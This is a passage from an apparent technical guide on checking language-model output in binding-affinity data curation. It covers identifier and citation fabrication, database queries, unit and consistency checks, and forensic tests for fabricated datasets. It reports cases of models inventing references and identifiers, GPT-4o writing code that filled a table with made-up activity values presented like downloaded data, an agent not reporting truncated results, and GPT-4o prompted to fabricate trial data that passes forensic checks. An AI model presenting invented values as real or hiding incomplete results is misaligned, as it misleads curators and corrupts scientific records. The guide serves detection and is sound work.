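A record can have the right structure and affinity but give a PubChem number that belongs to another compound, or a DOI (the permanent code of a published article) that leads to another paper. A curator who follows the link then compares the value with the wrong entry. The error does more damage when a program merges datasets by identifier, because the program assigns the affinity to the other compound and nobody checks the row.

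When a model estimates a pKd or writes a SMILES string, it can use what it has learned about similar molecules, but that doesn't help with identifiers. CAS, which runs a large registry of chemical substances, assigns its numbers in sequence and gives them no chemical meaning. A model can't work out caffeine's number from its structure, so unless it has memorised the number, it has to make one up.

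### Why models get identifiers wrong

*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compares how well language models match terms to arbitrary codes and to identifiers that resemble names. GPT-4o gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of protein names. Gene symbols are easy to infer from names; TP53, for example, abbreviates "tumor protein p53". GPT-4o gave the right code for only 35.6% of terms from the Gene Ontology, where the cell nucleus is GO:0005634, and 8.8% of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, where tremor is HP:0001337. Further training on 200 pairs from each vocabulary made Llama 3.1 8B better at gene symbols it had not been trained on, but hardly any better at new codes.

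How reliably a model gives the right code for a term depends mainly on how often people have used that code. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of about 23,000 terms. The models gave the right code for 0.3 to 0.4% of the terms that no curator had ever used to describe a disease or protein. Newer models have probably memorised more codes, but no model can have memorised the number of a compound registered after the model was trained.

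The target field of a binding record contains both a gene symbol and a UniProt number. A model can copy the symbol "ABL1" from a paper, and a program can then look up the UniProt number, P00519. Asking the model for the number directly may work for a well-known target like ABL1 but fail for an obscure one.

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, also found that names were more reliable than codes. They had ChatGPT generate about 13,000 pairs linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene, with an ontology identifier for every term. About 90% of the drug names and 88 to 97% of the disease names occurred in the relevant ontology. Only 49% of the symptoms did (61% with synonyms), partly because ChatGPT used everyday phrases such as "sad mood" for depression. The identifiers were often invalid or redundant, but the paper doesn't report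 how often. A program can easily find repeated identifiers by flagging any code that appears beside two different names.

A record can also be wrong when every name in it is correct. The paper's sample records link breast cancer with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug; asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug; and high cholesterol with fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

### From the check digit to the cited passage

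The cheapest check is on the format. A CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups, and the last is a check digit computed from the others. Caffeine is 58-08-2. To test the number, multiply the digits before the check digit by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and add the results:

8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52.

The last digit of the sum is 2, which matches the check digit. If a model wrote 58-09-2, the sum would be 53 and the number would fail. The test also catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits before the check digit, but it misses some single-digit errors. For example, changing the 0 to a 5 gives 58-58-2, which passes because the sum is 62. That is the real CAS number of puromycin dihydrochloride, an antibiotic. A number made up at random passes one time in ten, and PubChem, ChEMBL and PubMed numbers have no check digit.

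The next step is to check whether the identifier resolves, meaning that it leads to an entry. This catches unassigned numbers, but PubChem is so large that a wrong number often leads to a real compound. DOIs have the same problem. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. The model gave DOIs for 33 of the fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so a pipeline that accepted any working DOI would have passed them.

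A DOI lookup can fail even when the paper is real. Among the real papers GPT-4o cited, the DOI was the field most often wrong (51 of 135), so a program should search for the title before it rejects the source. The reference data can be wrong too. CAS warns that other resources sometimes list an incorrect CAS number for a compound.

If the identifier resolves, the program has to compare the database entry with the compound, target or paper named in the record. For a compound, it retrieves the structure under that identifier and compares InChIKeys. For a target, it compares the gene symbol and the species, because human and mouse ABL1 have different UniProt numbers. For a paper, it compares the title, authors, journal and year.

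*CiteAnchor* (2026), a system for checking citations, labels each field of a reference as matching, missing or conflicting. "Missing" covers inconclusive evidence, such as an incomplete author list, so a gap in an index doesn't count as proof of fabrication. The system also ignores index entries that exist only because another paper cites the work, since a fabricated reference that got into print could otherwise be used to confirm itself.

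*CiteCheck* (2026) separates citations that get a real paper's details wrong from citations that match no paper closely enough. A program can replace a wrong year or author with the one in the index, but if the paper does not exist, the value has no source and the record should not present it as reported.

Ordinary code should make these comparisons. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters whether a SMILES string and a drug name referred to the same molecule. When the name belonged to a structurally similar drug, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1% of the mismatches. Given the structure of one drug and the name of another, the models mostly took the identity and medical use from the name but answered a question about benzene rings from the structure. These models are fairly old, and larger ones may do better, but comparing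 two InChIKeys takes almost no computing time and doesn't depend on the model.

The last check is whether the cited passage contains the value. *RefVerifier* (2026) first compares the reference with three literature indexes and then looks for the full text. Before reading the claim, it compares the PDF's metadata and first page with the reference to confirm that the file is the right one. For a binding record, the passage should contain the compound's label, the target and the number. If the article is behind a paywall, the pipeline should mark the passage as unchecked.

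A pipeline can avoid much of this work by not having the model write identifiers. When it extracts records from a document, it can fill in the DOI itself based on which file it opened. Rao and colleagues also recorded the source of each structure and identifier, so users can tell one reported in the paper from one derived by OPSIN or found in PubChem.

### Twenty-six models asked for a missing reference

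In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models supply sources from memory. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, including chemistry and pharmacology, and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models from eight developers, without web search, for the title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. A program searched four indexes for each title, and people reviewed the possible matches.

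Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no paper. Another 28.0% named a real paper but got something else wrong, 14.9% were correct in every field checked, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of requests. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%.

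Models that were equally good at naming real papers could differ greatly in how well they described those papers. In the table, a reference counts as verifiable if its title belongs to a real paper and at least one of its identifiers leads to that paper.

| Model | Verifiable references | Of those, correct authors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
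| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Among all verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the others, so checking only the first author would miss most of these errors. Other responses gave a real title with the wrong identifier. One paired the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

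A real paper cited with errors is a much smaller problem for a curator than an invented one, because a title search will find it. But Topaz and colleagues didn't test whether the papers supported the passages, so even the 14.9% may include references that are useless as sources.

The averages include many small and old models. For the five released in 2026, the fabrication rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of responses were correct in every field. The test may also be harder than an ordinary request, because 50 of the 69 removed references were fabricated, and some of the passages that cited them may have no suitable source. The models almost never repeated the fabricated references already in print, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch few new ones.

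Most of the same researchers had earlier audited references in published papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 articles, according to a 2026 statement from the University of Eastern Finland. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the audit left out references without PubMed numbers and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. The audit also couldn't establish that AI caused the fabrications.

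But that is about one fabricated reference in 24,000, so a reference copied from a paper is much more likely to be real than one from a model's memory. A pipeline that follows a paper's citations, for instance to find an assay protocol, should still run the same checks on them.

### Querying a database through a model

A model with access to a database doesn't need to have memorized the data, but its queries must retrieve the right records. In *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, Sze and Hassoun (2025) tested GPT-4o with web search on eight standard PubChem tasks. They first asked it for the answer and then, where possible, for a URL that would run the query on PubChem's servers. The table covers six of the tasks.

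| Task | Answer from GPT-4o | Query address |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins that interact with losartan, a blood pressure drug | incomplete, with unrelated additions | not possible |
| Drug-like compounds similar to losartan | wrong | correct |
| Compounds with a similar 3D shape | wrong | correct |
| Activity data for compounds that share a substructure | none, then invented data | correct |
| Drugs that target a given gene | 7 of 14 | faulty |
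| Stereoisomers and isotopic forms of valsartan | wrong | faulty |

GPT-4o answered none of the eight tasks fully. Three of the five query addresses it wrote were correct, but Sze and Hassoun had to supply detailed instructions and run the queries themselves. In its direct answers, GPT-4o used Wikipedia despite instructions to use only PubChem, and it listed candesartan and olmesartan with the wrong PubChem numbers. In the activity task, it first sent the user to the website, then, after a more detailed prompt, wrote code that filled a table with made-up numbers. This last failure is the most serious for binding data because the table looked like downloaded data.

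GPT-4o is now an old model, but later evidence also supports separating the query from the answer. In May 2026, the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, published *Natural language querying of biological databases with large language models* (Makarov, Stroganov and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 ways to turn a question into a database query. The comparison used five models and Open Targets, a database that links drug targets to diseases. Simply asking a model to write the query failed on almost all complex questions, even when the prompt described the whole database. Human-written query templates were 100% accurate but worked only for the questions and database they were written for. Systems in which several models challenged one another and consulted the user were 83 to 98% accurate with OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models.

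Makarov and colleagues recommend combining multi-agent systems with fixed queries for simple lookups. A curation pipeline mostly needs fixed queries, since it repeats the same lookup thousands of times to find which measurements exist for a given compound and target. A person can write that query once and test it. The model then only has to identify which compound and target a text refers to.

Even a correct request can return incomplete data. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited a model's use of 15 biological databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of connectors for AI agents. They confirmed 91 cases where a call seemed to succeed but data were missing or altered without warning. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 in the connectors. The most common problem was missing data or fields. The agent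 usually reported an outright error, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be cut off.

Singh and colleagues tested suspected weak points, so their 91 cases don't give a failure rate. None of the 15 databases specialises in binding data, but the same faults could easily affect a binding record. If a connector returned only the first 1,000 of BindingDB's 8,610 measurements for ABL1, an agent could report that a compound had never been tested when its value was in row 5,000.

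### Errors that remain after a successful lookup

In the Pistoia Alliance study, the largest remaining source of error was failure to recognise entities, for example that "ALS" means amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A wrong choice is hard to detect later, because the fields retrieved afterwards are all genuine and consistent with each other. *MetaboT* (2025), a system that answers questions about compounds found in plants, uses a separate tool to look up the identifiers for names before the model writes the query. A curator can then check a short list of names and identifiers instead of a finished query.

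Salt forms are a common source of confusion. In the losartan task, GPT-4o interpreted the drug's name as including a salt. Imatinib has the CAS number 152459-95-5 and its mesylate has 220127-57-1. Both have valid check digits, so checking the digits won't reveal a swap. Requiring an exact match with a PubChem synonym doesn't help either, because "imatinib mesylate" is listed as a synonym of imatinib. For a Kd in nanomolar the mix-up is often harmless, because the same molecule binds once the salt has dissolved. But if the paper gives a concentration in nanograms per millilitre, using the wrong molecular weight (494 for imatinib, 590 for the mesylate) shifts the converted value by about 20%. The record should keep the name as printed and store the salt separately from the parent structure.

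*Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) distinguishes two errors in merging entries. False splits leave one compound under several entries, and false merges combine different compounds. False merges are worse for binding data because they give a compound affinities that belong to another. The registry of some 46,000 compounds in *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) contained 66 groups in which several PubChem numbers shared one full InChIKey. The paper merged only one pair, the only one drawn with exactly the same atoms and bonds. Most of the other groups may be different drawings of one compound, such as tautomers, but keeping them apart is easier to undo than a wrong merge.

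A wrong query can also return plausible data. A search for ABL1 that omits the species or mutation will include values for other forms of the protein. Even a correct query can return mixed data if the database's search can't distinguish between forms. In Singh and colleagues' audit, the search in one database didn't separate a protein from its chemically modified form. This matters for kinase data because phosphorylated and non-phosphorylated ABL1 can bind a drug with different strengths.

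A model can also misread a correct result. The agent in the same audit described a score as a general measure of confidence, although the documentation defines it as −10 times the logarithm of a statistical value. Confusing a pKd with a Kd would be a similar mistake. To prevent that confusion, a program should copy the value, unit and relation sign from the database's response into the record without passing them through the model. It should also save the query, the date and the number of rows returned, so that a curator can rerun the search and check whether anything is missing.

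## Checking whether a number can be right

A record can name the right compound, target and article and still contain a wrong number. A pipeline can catch some of these errors without a second source by checking whether the fields in a row agree with one another. If a row gives a Kd of 10 nM and a pKd of 5, at least one of them is wrong.

These checks mainly find copying and conversion errors. They catch few fabricated affinities, because the values that models make up are usually plausible.

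### Units, ranges and contradictions

A program can catch a mix-up of nanomolar and micromolar by redoing the conversion from the printed value and unit. It should also check the relation sign, which reverses when Kd is converted to pKd. A Kd of ">10,000 nM" corresponds to a pKd of "<5", so a row that kept the ">" would wrongly indicate binding tighter than 10 µM.

*Activity, assay and target data curation and quality in the ChEMBL database* (Papadatos, Gaulton and colleagues, 2015) describes the automatic checks that ChEMBL runs before each release. One check flags IC50 and Ki values below 0.01 nM or above 100 µM, with wider limits for fragments, small molecules that often bind weakly. In release 20, the range checks for all types of activity flagged 187,108 records, or 1.7%. ChEMBL keeps the flagged values because some are genuine.

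A range this wide misses many unit errors. A thousandfold error turns an IC50 of 30 nM into 30 µM or 0.03 nM, both within the limits, and the same applies to every value between 10 and 100 nM. Published values are also most common in that interval. *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* (Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) found about 30% of pIC50 values there.

Comparing rows within the dataset catches more errors. If two rows for the same compound and target differ by a factor of exactly 1,000 or 1,000,000, one probably repeats the other with the wrong unit. Papadatos and colleagues give an example of this, where a paper cited several Ki values in the wrong unit from an earlier paper by the same corresponding authors.

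Exact duplicates are suspicious too, since two laboratories rarely get the same number to the last digit. Usually a later paper has cited the earlier result. When Kalliokoski and colleagues removed exact duplicates from ChEMBL's IC50 data, along with any values then left with no other measurement to compare, their set shrank from 85,705 values to 33,187. They also removed pairs that differed by less than 0.02 log units, since such small differences often come from rounding. Several different values in one paper aren't necessarily errors, because a chemist may have tested a mixture of mirror-image forms and then each form separately.

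Values with relation signs can also contradict other values. A compound can't have a Kd of both ">10,000 nM" and "50 nM" in the same assay, although it can in two assays that use different forms of the protein. Kalliokoski and colleagues also found a case where a paper gave a range and ChEMBL recorded one end of it as an exact value. The row was consistent, so the error could be found only by checking the paper.

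### Free energy and rate constants

Some papers report the binding free energy, ΔG, beside the dissociation constant. The two are related by

ΔG = RT ln Kd,

where R is the gas constant (0.001987 kcal per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and Kd is in moles per litre. At 298 K, a Kd of 10 nM gives −10.9 kcal/mol and 10 µM gives −6.8. Each log unit corresponds to 1.36 kcal/mol, so a unit slip creates a mismatch of 4.1.

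The formula assumes a true equilibrium constant for one molecule binding one site, and a standard concentration of one mole per litre. It doesn't apply to an IC50. It must also use the temperature of the experiment. At 310 K, the same 10 nM gives −11.3 kcal/mol, and converting this back at 298 K would give a Kd of about 5 nM.

For the host–guest pair described earlier, α-cyclodextrin and trans-anethole, Ma and colleagues also list a ΔG of −16.27 kJ/mol at 298 K. This agrees with the Ka of 710 litres per mole, since RT ln 710 is 16.27 kJ/mol. If a model copied the energy but wrote "kcal", the implied Kd would fall from 1.4 millimolar to about 1 picomolar, and comparing it with the Ka would reveal the billionfold error.

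A mismatch between Kd and ΔG is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of correctness. Researchers often calculate ΔG from Kd, in which case agreement shows only that they converted it correctly. A language model can also invent a Kd and calculate the matching ΔG.

Surface plasmon resonance allows a similar check, because it can measure how fast a compound binds and leaves. For simple one-step binding, Kd is the dissociation rate constant divided by the association rate constant. A dissociation rate constant of 0.01 per second and an association rate constant of 1,000,000 litres per mole per second give a Kd of 10 nM.

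### Ki and IC50 from the same assay

For a competitive inhibitor, rearranging the earlier Cheng–Prusoff equation gives

Ki = IC50 / (1 + [S]/Km).

Suppose a laboratory measures an IC50 of 100 nM for an ATP-competitive kinase inhibitor at an ATP concentration of 100 µM, and the kinase has a Km of 25 µM for ATP. Ki is the IC50 divided by 1 + [ATP]/Km, which is 5 here, so Ki is 20 nM. If the record lists a Ki of 500 nM, someone probably multiplied by 5 instead of dividing. The divisor is never below 1, so a Ki above the IC50 from the same assay is suspect.

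The equation assumes that the inhibitor binds reversibly, competes with a single substrate, reaches equilibrium and is present in large excess over the enzyme. Some inhibitors also bind the enzyme when the substrate is already attached. These inhibitors have two inhibition constants, and one can be higher than the IC50, so a curator should check the mechanism before rejecting a value for that reason.

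The enzyme concentration also limits how low an IC50 can be. If each inhibitor molecule blocks only one enzyme molecule at a time, halving the activity takes at least half as many inhibitor molecules as enzyme molecules. An IC50 of 2 nM is therefore impossible with 20 nM of active enzyme.

These rules hold only within a single assay. Kalliokoski and colleagues compared 11,556 pairs of Ki and IC50 values for the same compound and protein, measured in different assays. On average, the IC50 was 2.3 times the Ki, close to the factor of 2 that the equation gives when [S] equals Km. But in many pairs the Ki was higher. If the scatter they found is normally distributed, the Ki would exceed the IC50 by chance in about 36% of pairs.

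The average factor is also a poor substitute for a calculation. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) calls the rule that IC50 is about twice Ki "a rather crude approximation". An exact conversion is generally impossible for BindingDB and ChEMBL records because it requires the substrate concentration and a Km that varies with temperature, pH and salinity. If every Ki value in a model's output is exactly half the IC50, the model or a program has probably applied the rule, and the record should label those values as calculated.

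### How much real measurements differ

Comparing a value with other measurements of the same compound and target can reveal errors that aren't visible from the row alone. This is difficult because genuine measurements also disagree. One compound in ChEMBL has eight Ki values for the dopamine D2 receptor, ranging from 0.067 to 260 nM, according to *How Sure Can We Be about ML Methods-Based Evaluation of Compound Activity*.

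Kalliokoski and colleagues estimated the noise in IC50 data from pairs of values whose papers had no authors in common. A single pIC50 had a standard deviation of 0.68 log units, or a factor of 4.8. Repeated tests of two reference compounds at Novartis had standard deviations of only 0.17 and 0.22. The same group had earlier estimated 0.54 for Ki values from different laboratories.

Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, compared values for the same compound in different ChEMBL assays. They removed pairs with identical values and pairs that differed by exactly three log units. Of the remaining IC50 pairs, 64% differed by more than 0.3 log units (a factor of two) and 27% by more than one log unit. Requiring the recorded assay details to match lowered these shares to 48% and 13%, but discarded almost 99% of the data.

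Among the Ki pairs, 67% differed by more than 0.3 log units and 30% by more than one, even though Ki values should be easier to compare because they don't depend on the substrate concentration. Matching the assay details didn't help. Much of the remaining disagreement came from a group of papers on carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that converts carbon dioxide to bicarbonate. These papers shared a corresponding author and gave inconsistent values for the same compounds, a problem Landrum and Riniker could confirm only by reading the papers.

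Kinase measurements seem to be especially noisy. In *Toward Assay-Aware Bioactivity Model(er)s*, repeated measurements had a mean absolute deviation of 0.83 log units overall and 1.16 for tyrosine kinases, the family that includes ABL1. Grouping similar assays reduced the kinase figure to 0.84. A pipeline should therefore match the protein form and the assay type before it compares values.

Standard protocols don't remove the differences either. In *Multi-laboratory comparisons of manual patch clamp hERG data generated using standardized protocols*, five laboratories tested 28 drugs on hERG, a heart protein that can be dangerous to block. Results with little scatter within one experiment were no closer to the five-laboratory average than results with more scatter. A small error bar in a paper is therefore weak evidence that another laboratory would get a similar result.

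### Choosing a tolerance

The standard deviation of 0.68 log units is for a single IC50 measurement. When a program compares two measurements, both contribute noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.68, or 0.96 log units. For Ki, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.76. If the differences are normally distributed, 95% of genuine pairs would differ by less than 1.9 log units for IC50 and 1.5 for Ki.

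Kalliokoski and colleagues also went back to the original papers for ten pairs at each of seven sizes of difference.

| Difference in pIC50 | Invalid pairs out of 10 | Doubtful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 to 7.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 4 |

Unit errors were the most common cause, followed by the wrong receptor subtype and cell tests recorded as tests on purified protein. Ten pairs per row is a small sample, but errors become much more frequent at a difference somewhere between 1.1 and 1.5 log units. For values from different laboratories, a difference of 1.5 log units, or about thirtyfold, is therefore a sensible threshold for sending a record back to its source. For repeated tests in one laboratory, a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a limit of about 0.6 log units, or fourfold.

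*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* used a stricter rule, keeping compounds with both Ki and IC50 data only if the medians differed by no more than one log unit. This excluded 49 compounds. Such a rule can suit a training set, where losing some genuine data does little harm. A curated database should keep genuine disagreements, so curators should recheck the paper when the difference is large instead of deleting the data automatically.

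The normal curve is an approximation. *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* found that extreme differences between assays are more common than the curve predicts, and that one laboratory's results can all be shifted relative to another's. Comparing all the compounds that two papers share helps explain a discrepancy. If every value is off by a similar amount, the assay conditions or units probably differ, whereas a single outlier suggests an error in one record.

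Other kinds of measurement need their own limits. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) reports that DC50 values for the same PROTAC differ between laboratories by a median of 3.7-fold, and by 49-fold at the 95th percentile.

### Fabricated values inside the noise

In the earlier example of fabrication, a model entered a Kd of 35 nM for a compound that nobody had tested against ABL1. The value is within ChEMBL's range and corresponds to a pKd of 7.46 and a ΔG of −10.2 kcal/mol, both of which the model could also supply. If a laboratory later measured the compound, the false entry would be within the 1.5-log tolerance of any result from 1.1 nM to 1.1 µM.

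Even poor estimates often pass this check. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model on the affinity task in SupraBench, had a root-mean-square error of 1.68 log units when prompted without examples. If its errors are normally distributed, about 63% of its guesses would fall within the tolerance. Tightening the limit to 0.3 log units would catch more of these guesses but also flag most genuine pairs.

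No numerical check can separate a good guess from a measurement, so a checker has to establish where the number came from. Finding the same digits in a document isn't enough. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

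Their own program also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result, and whether that match is better than for similar numbers nearby. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too. Missing provenance is therefore a reason for a person to check a record, but it doesn't prove the value is false. The rates may differ for binding data because the agents were reporting their own computer experiments, but the 730 nM example showed the same problem.

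### Patterns across a whole dataset

Fabricated values that look normal one at a time may form unusual patterns together. The simplest test is to count how often each last digit occurs. In a finely measured quantity, the last digit is nearly random, so each of the ten digits should occur about equally often. A chi-square test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each digit, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. A total above 16.9 occurs by chance in about 5% of genuine datasets. This test doesn't require a published value for each compound, unlike the digit-retention test for recall.

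Laboratories' preference for round numbers often breaks this assumption in affinity data. A fair test compares the digits with those in trusted records of the same kind. It uses the numbers as printed, because converting them to pKd changes the digits.

First digits in data that span many powers of ten are expected to follow Benford's law, which gives first digit a a share of log10((a + 1)/a), or 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, list requirements for applying the law, including at least 250 observations, little rounding and, ideally, a range from 1 to 100,000. Affinities in nanomolar can cover such a range, but pKd values can't. Data fabricated by a language model may also pass the test, because *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that these models favour small digits even in tasks where all digits should be equally common.

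Other signs are repeated values, columns that rise too smoothly and identical numbers of decimals. In a binding table, a Kd that halves with each added carbon atom (80, 40, 20, 10 nM) would be suspiciously neat, as would a Ki for SRC that is always seven times the one for ABL1. Correlations can also be suspiciously weak, since compounds that bind one kinase often bind a close relative. Crone and Green describe a test that compares the correlations in a suspect dataset with those in several genuine ones. The test needs comparable raw data, which may not exist for a new target.

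Another test is whether the error bars vary as much as they should. Crone and Green recount how the psychologist Uri Simonsohn noticed that a researcher had reported almost identical standard deviations for very different averages. The researcher later had five papers retracted. With only three repeats per compound, standard deviations should vary by about half their average size, so a table in which every error is exactly 10% of the Kd is unlikely to record real repeats.

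### The fabricated eye-surgery trial

In 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 produce data for a trial that never took place. The false data compared two types of corneal transplant and favoured one of them. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both. The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague to examine the data, and they found inconsistencies, but only after a thorough check.

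*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* checks the same data with a short program. No values were missing, some patients' names didn't match their sex, many patients were exactly 17 years old and some operations fell on weekends. The second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed, but the correlations between variables showed no major flaw. Most of the clear evidence came from knowing how hospitals work, and curators can use their knowledge of laboratories in the same way. For example, a table with a number for every compound and target, no ">" signs and pH 7.4 in every row would deserve a closer look.

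In a follow-up published in 2025, Taloni, Coco and seven co-authors had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication, including repetitive last digits and very weak correlations. The researchers then gave a customised GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws. In 12 new datasets, 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, genuine data would fail about 15 of 304 tests.

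Detectors also go out of date quickly. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a program trained to recognise fabricated tables in papers on language technology. The program checks for signs such as repeated values and uniform decimals, and tests whether the digits are unusual for a table with those headings. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 93.3% of papers by GPT-4o, the model that had written its training examples, but only 21.8% of those by GPT-5.2. If 10 of 1,000 papers came from GPT-5.2, it would flag about two of them along with 53 genuine ones. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers a person should examine.

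### How many records the tests need

Except for the minimum for Benford's law, the figures below are calculated for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the pattern.

| Pattern | Records needed |
|---|---|
| One last digit occurs twice as often as expected (20% instead of 10%) | about 140 |
| One last digit occurs one and a half times as often (15%) | about 560 |
| First digits depart from Benford's law | at least 250 |
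| An expected correlation of 0.5 between two targets is absent | about 30 compounds |
| An expected correlation of 0.3 is absent | about 85 compounds |

A team that runs many tests needs a stricter threshold, and therefore more records, to avoid frequent false alarms. Crone and Green also warn that an anomaly alone doesn't establish misconduct. In a curation pipeline, a faulty conversion or a rounding rule can produce an anomaly just as easily as fabrication can.

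None of these tests can show whether a single row is false. A Kd of 37 nM ends in 7, which is as likely as any other last digit. The tests also fail to detect a few false rows among many real ones. If 20 of 1,000 records were fabricated and all 20 ended in 7, the share of 7s would rise only from 10% to about 12%, and the chi-square total would be around 3.6, far below the threshold of 16.9. The tests work better on separate batches, such as all the rows produced by one model or one prompt version, because a fault in that step then affects a larger share of the data.

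## Comparing claims with reference databases and correcting them

Comparing a record with an outside reference can sometimes distinguish a good guess from a measurement, which checks within the record can't do. For example, a program can quickly check a model's molecular formula against the compound's PubChem entry, which also supplies the right formula if the model's is wrong. In July 2026, Polat and colleagues tested a system that feeds such reference values back to the model. Their tests covered formulas and properties of crystals but no binding affinities, so the error rates don't apply to a Kd field. However, an affinity check would follow the same steps, and the study measured each one separately.

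### How the verifier works

In the test, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered 528 prompts. Each prompt named a substance and specified conditions such as the crystal form, so that it had a definite answer. Of the prompts, 141 concerned a molecule's formula. Most of the others concerned a crystal's symmetry (its space group or crystal system), its formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) or its band gap (the energy an electron needs before the material conducts). The substances fell into four levels of rarity, based on PubChem number, from well known to rare or recently reported.

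The verifier is ordinary code that searches the answer for text that looks like a formula, a SMILES string or a value with units, and links each match to the nearest substance name. It matches whole words only, so a claim about nitrobenzene doesn't count as one about benzene. It then runs the least demanding check that can settle the claim.

| Check | What it compares | Share of claims it settled |
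|---|---|---|
| Syntax | whether a formula or SMILES string is well formed | 40.9% |
| Identity | the formula in PubChem, or the space group of the named crystal | 48.7% |
| Tabulated property | formation energy and band gap in the Materials Project, a database of computed properties; dipole moment in a US government database | 10.4% |
| New quantum-mechanical calculation | any property without an entry | none |

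Formulas and space groups have to match exactly. Formation energies have a tolerance of 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%.

Suppose a model gives the antibiotic ampicillin the formula C16H18N2O4S. The formula passes the syntax check because it is well formed, but it fails the PubChem check because it belongs to penicillin G. The program then puts the correct formula, C16H19N3O4S, into a new prompt, and the model answers again. If an answer passes every check, the program leaves it unchanged.

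### Errors concentrate on rare compounds

Without correction, the models made no formula errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% of formulas wrong in the rarest group. Of the 98 wrong formulas in the first run, 69 were in the rarest group and 27 in the next. Typical errors involved recent drugs such as sotorasib (lung cancer) and lenacapavir (HIV). A curator who tests a model only on well-known drugs such as aspirin and imatinib would therefore miss almost all of its errors.

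The correction loop lowered the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%. Most of the improvement came from two models. Net corrections in the table are the number of wrong answers the loop fixed minus the number of correct answers it made wrong.

| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after | Net formulas corrected | Net formation energies corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 | 5 |
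| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 made almost no formula errors for the verifier to correct, while nearly half of Qwen3-235B's formulas were wrong. But a model that rarely gets formulas wrong can still make more mistakes on another kind of fact. When Polat and colleagues asked for the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes, GPT-5.5 was right 82% of the time without the loop and 93% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 88% to 99%. They call both gains suggestive because neither is clearly significant after accounting for the number of tests. Half-lives are measured numbers, like affinities, but each isotope has one accepted value.

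The 4% also leaves out answers in which the program found no formula. These made up 22% of the total both with and without correction. If they are counted as failures, the failure rate was about 39% without correction and 25% with it.

### The correction formula

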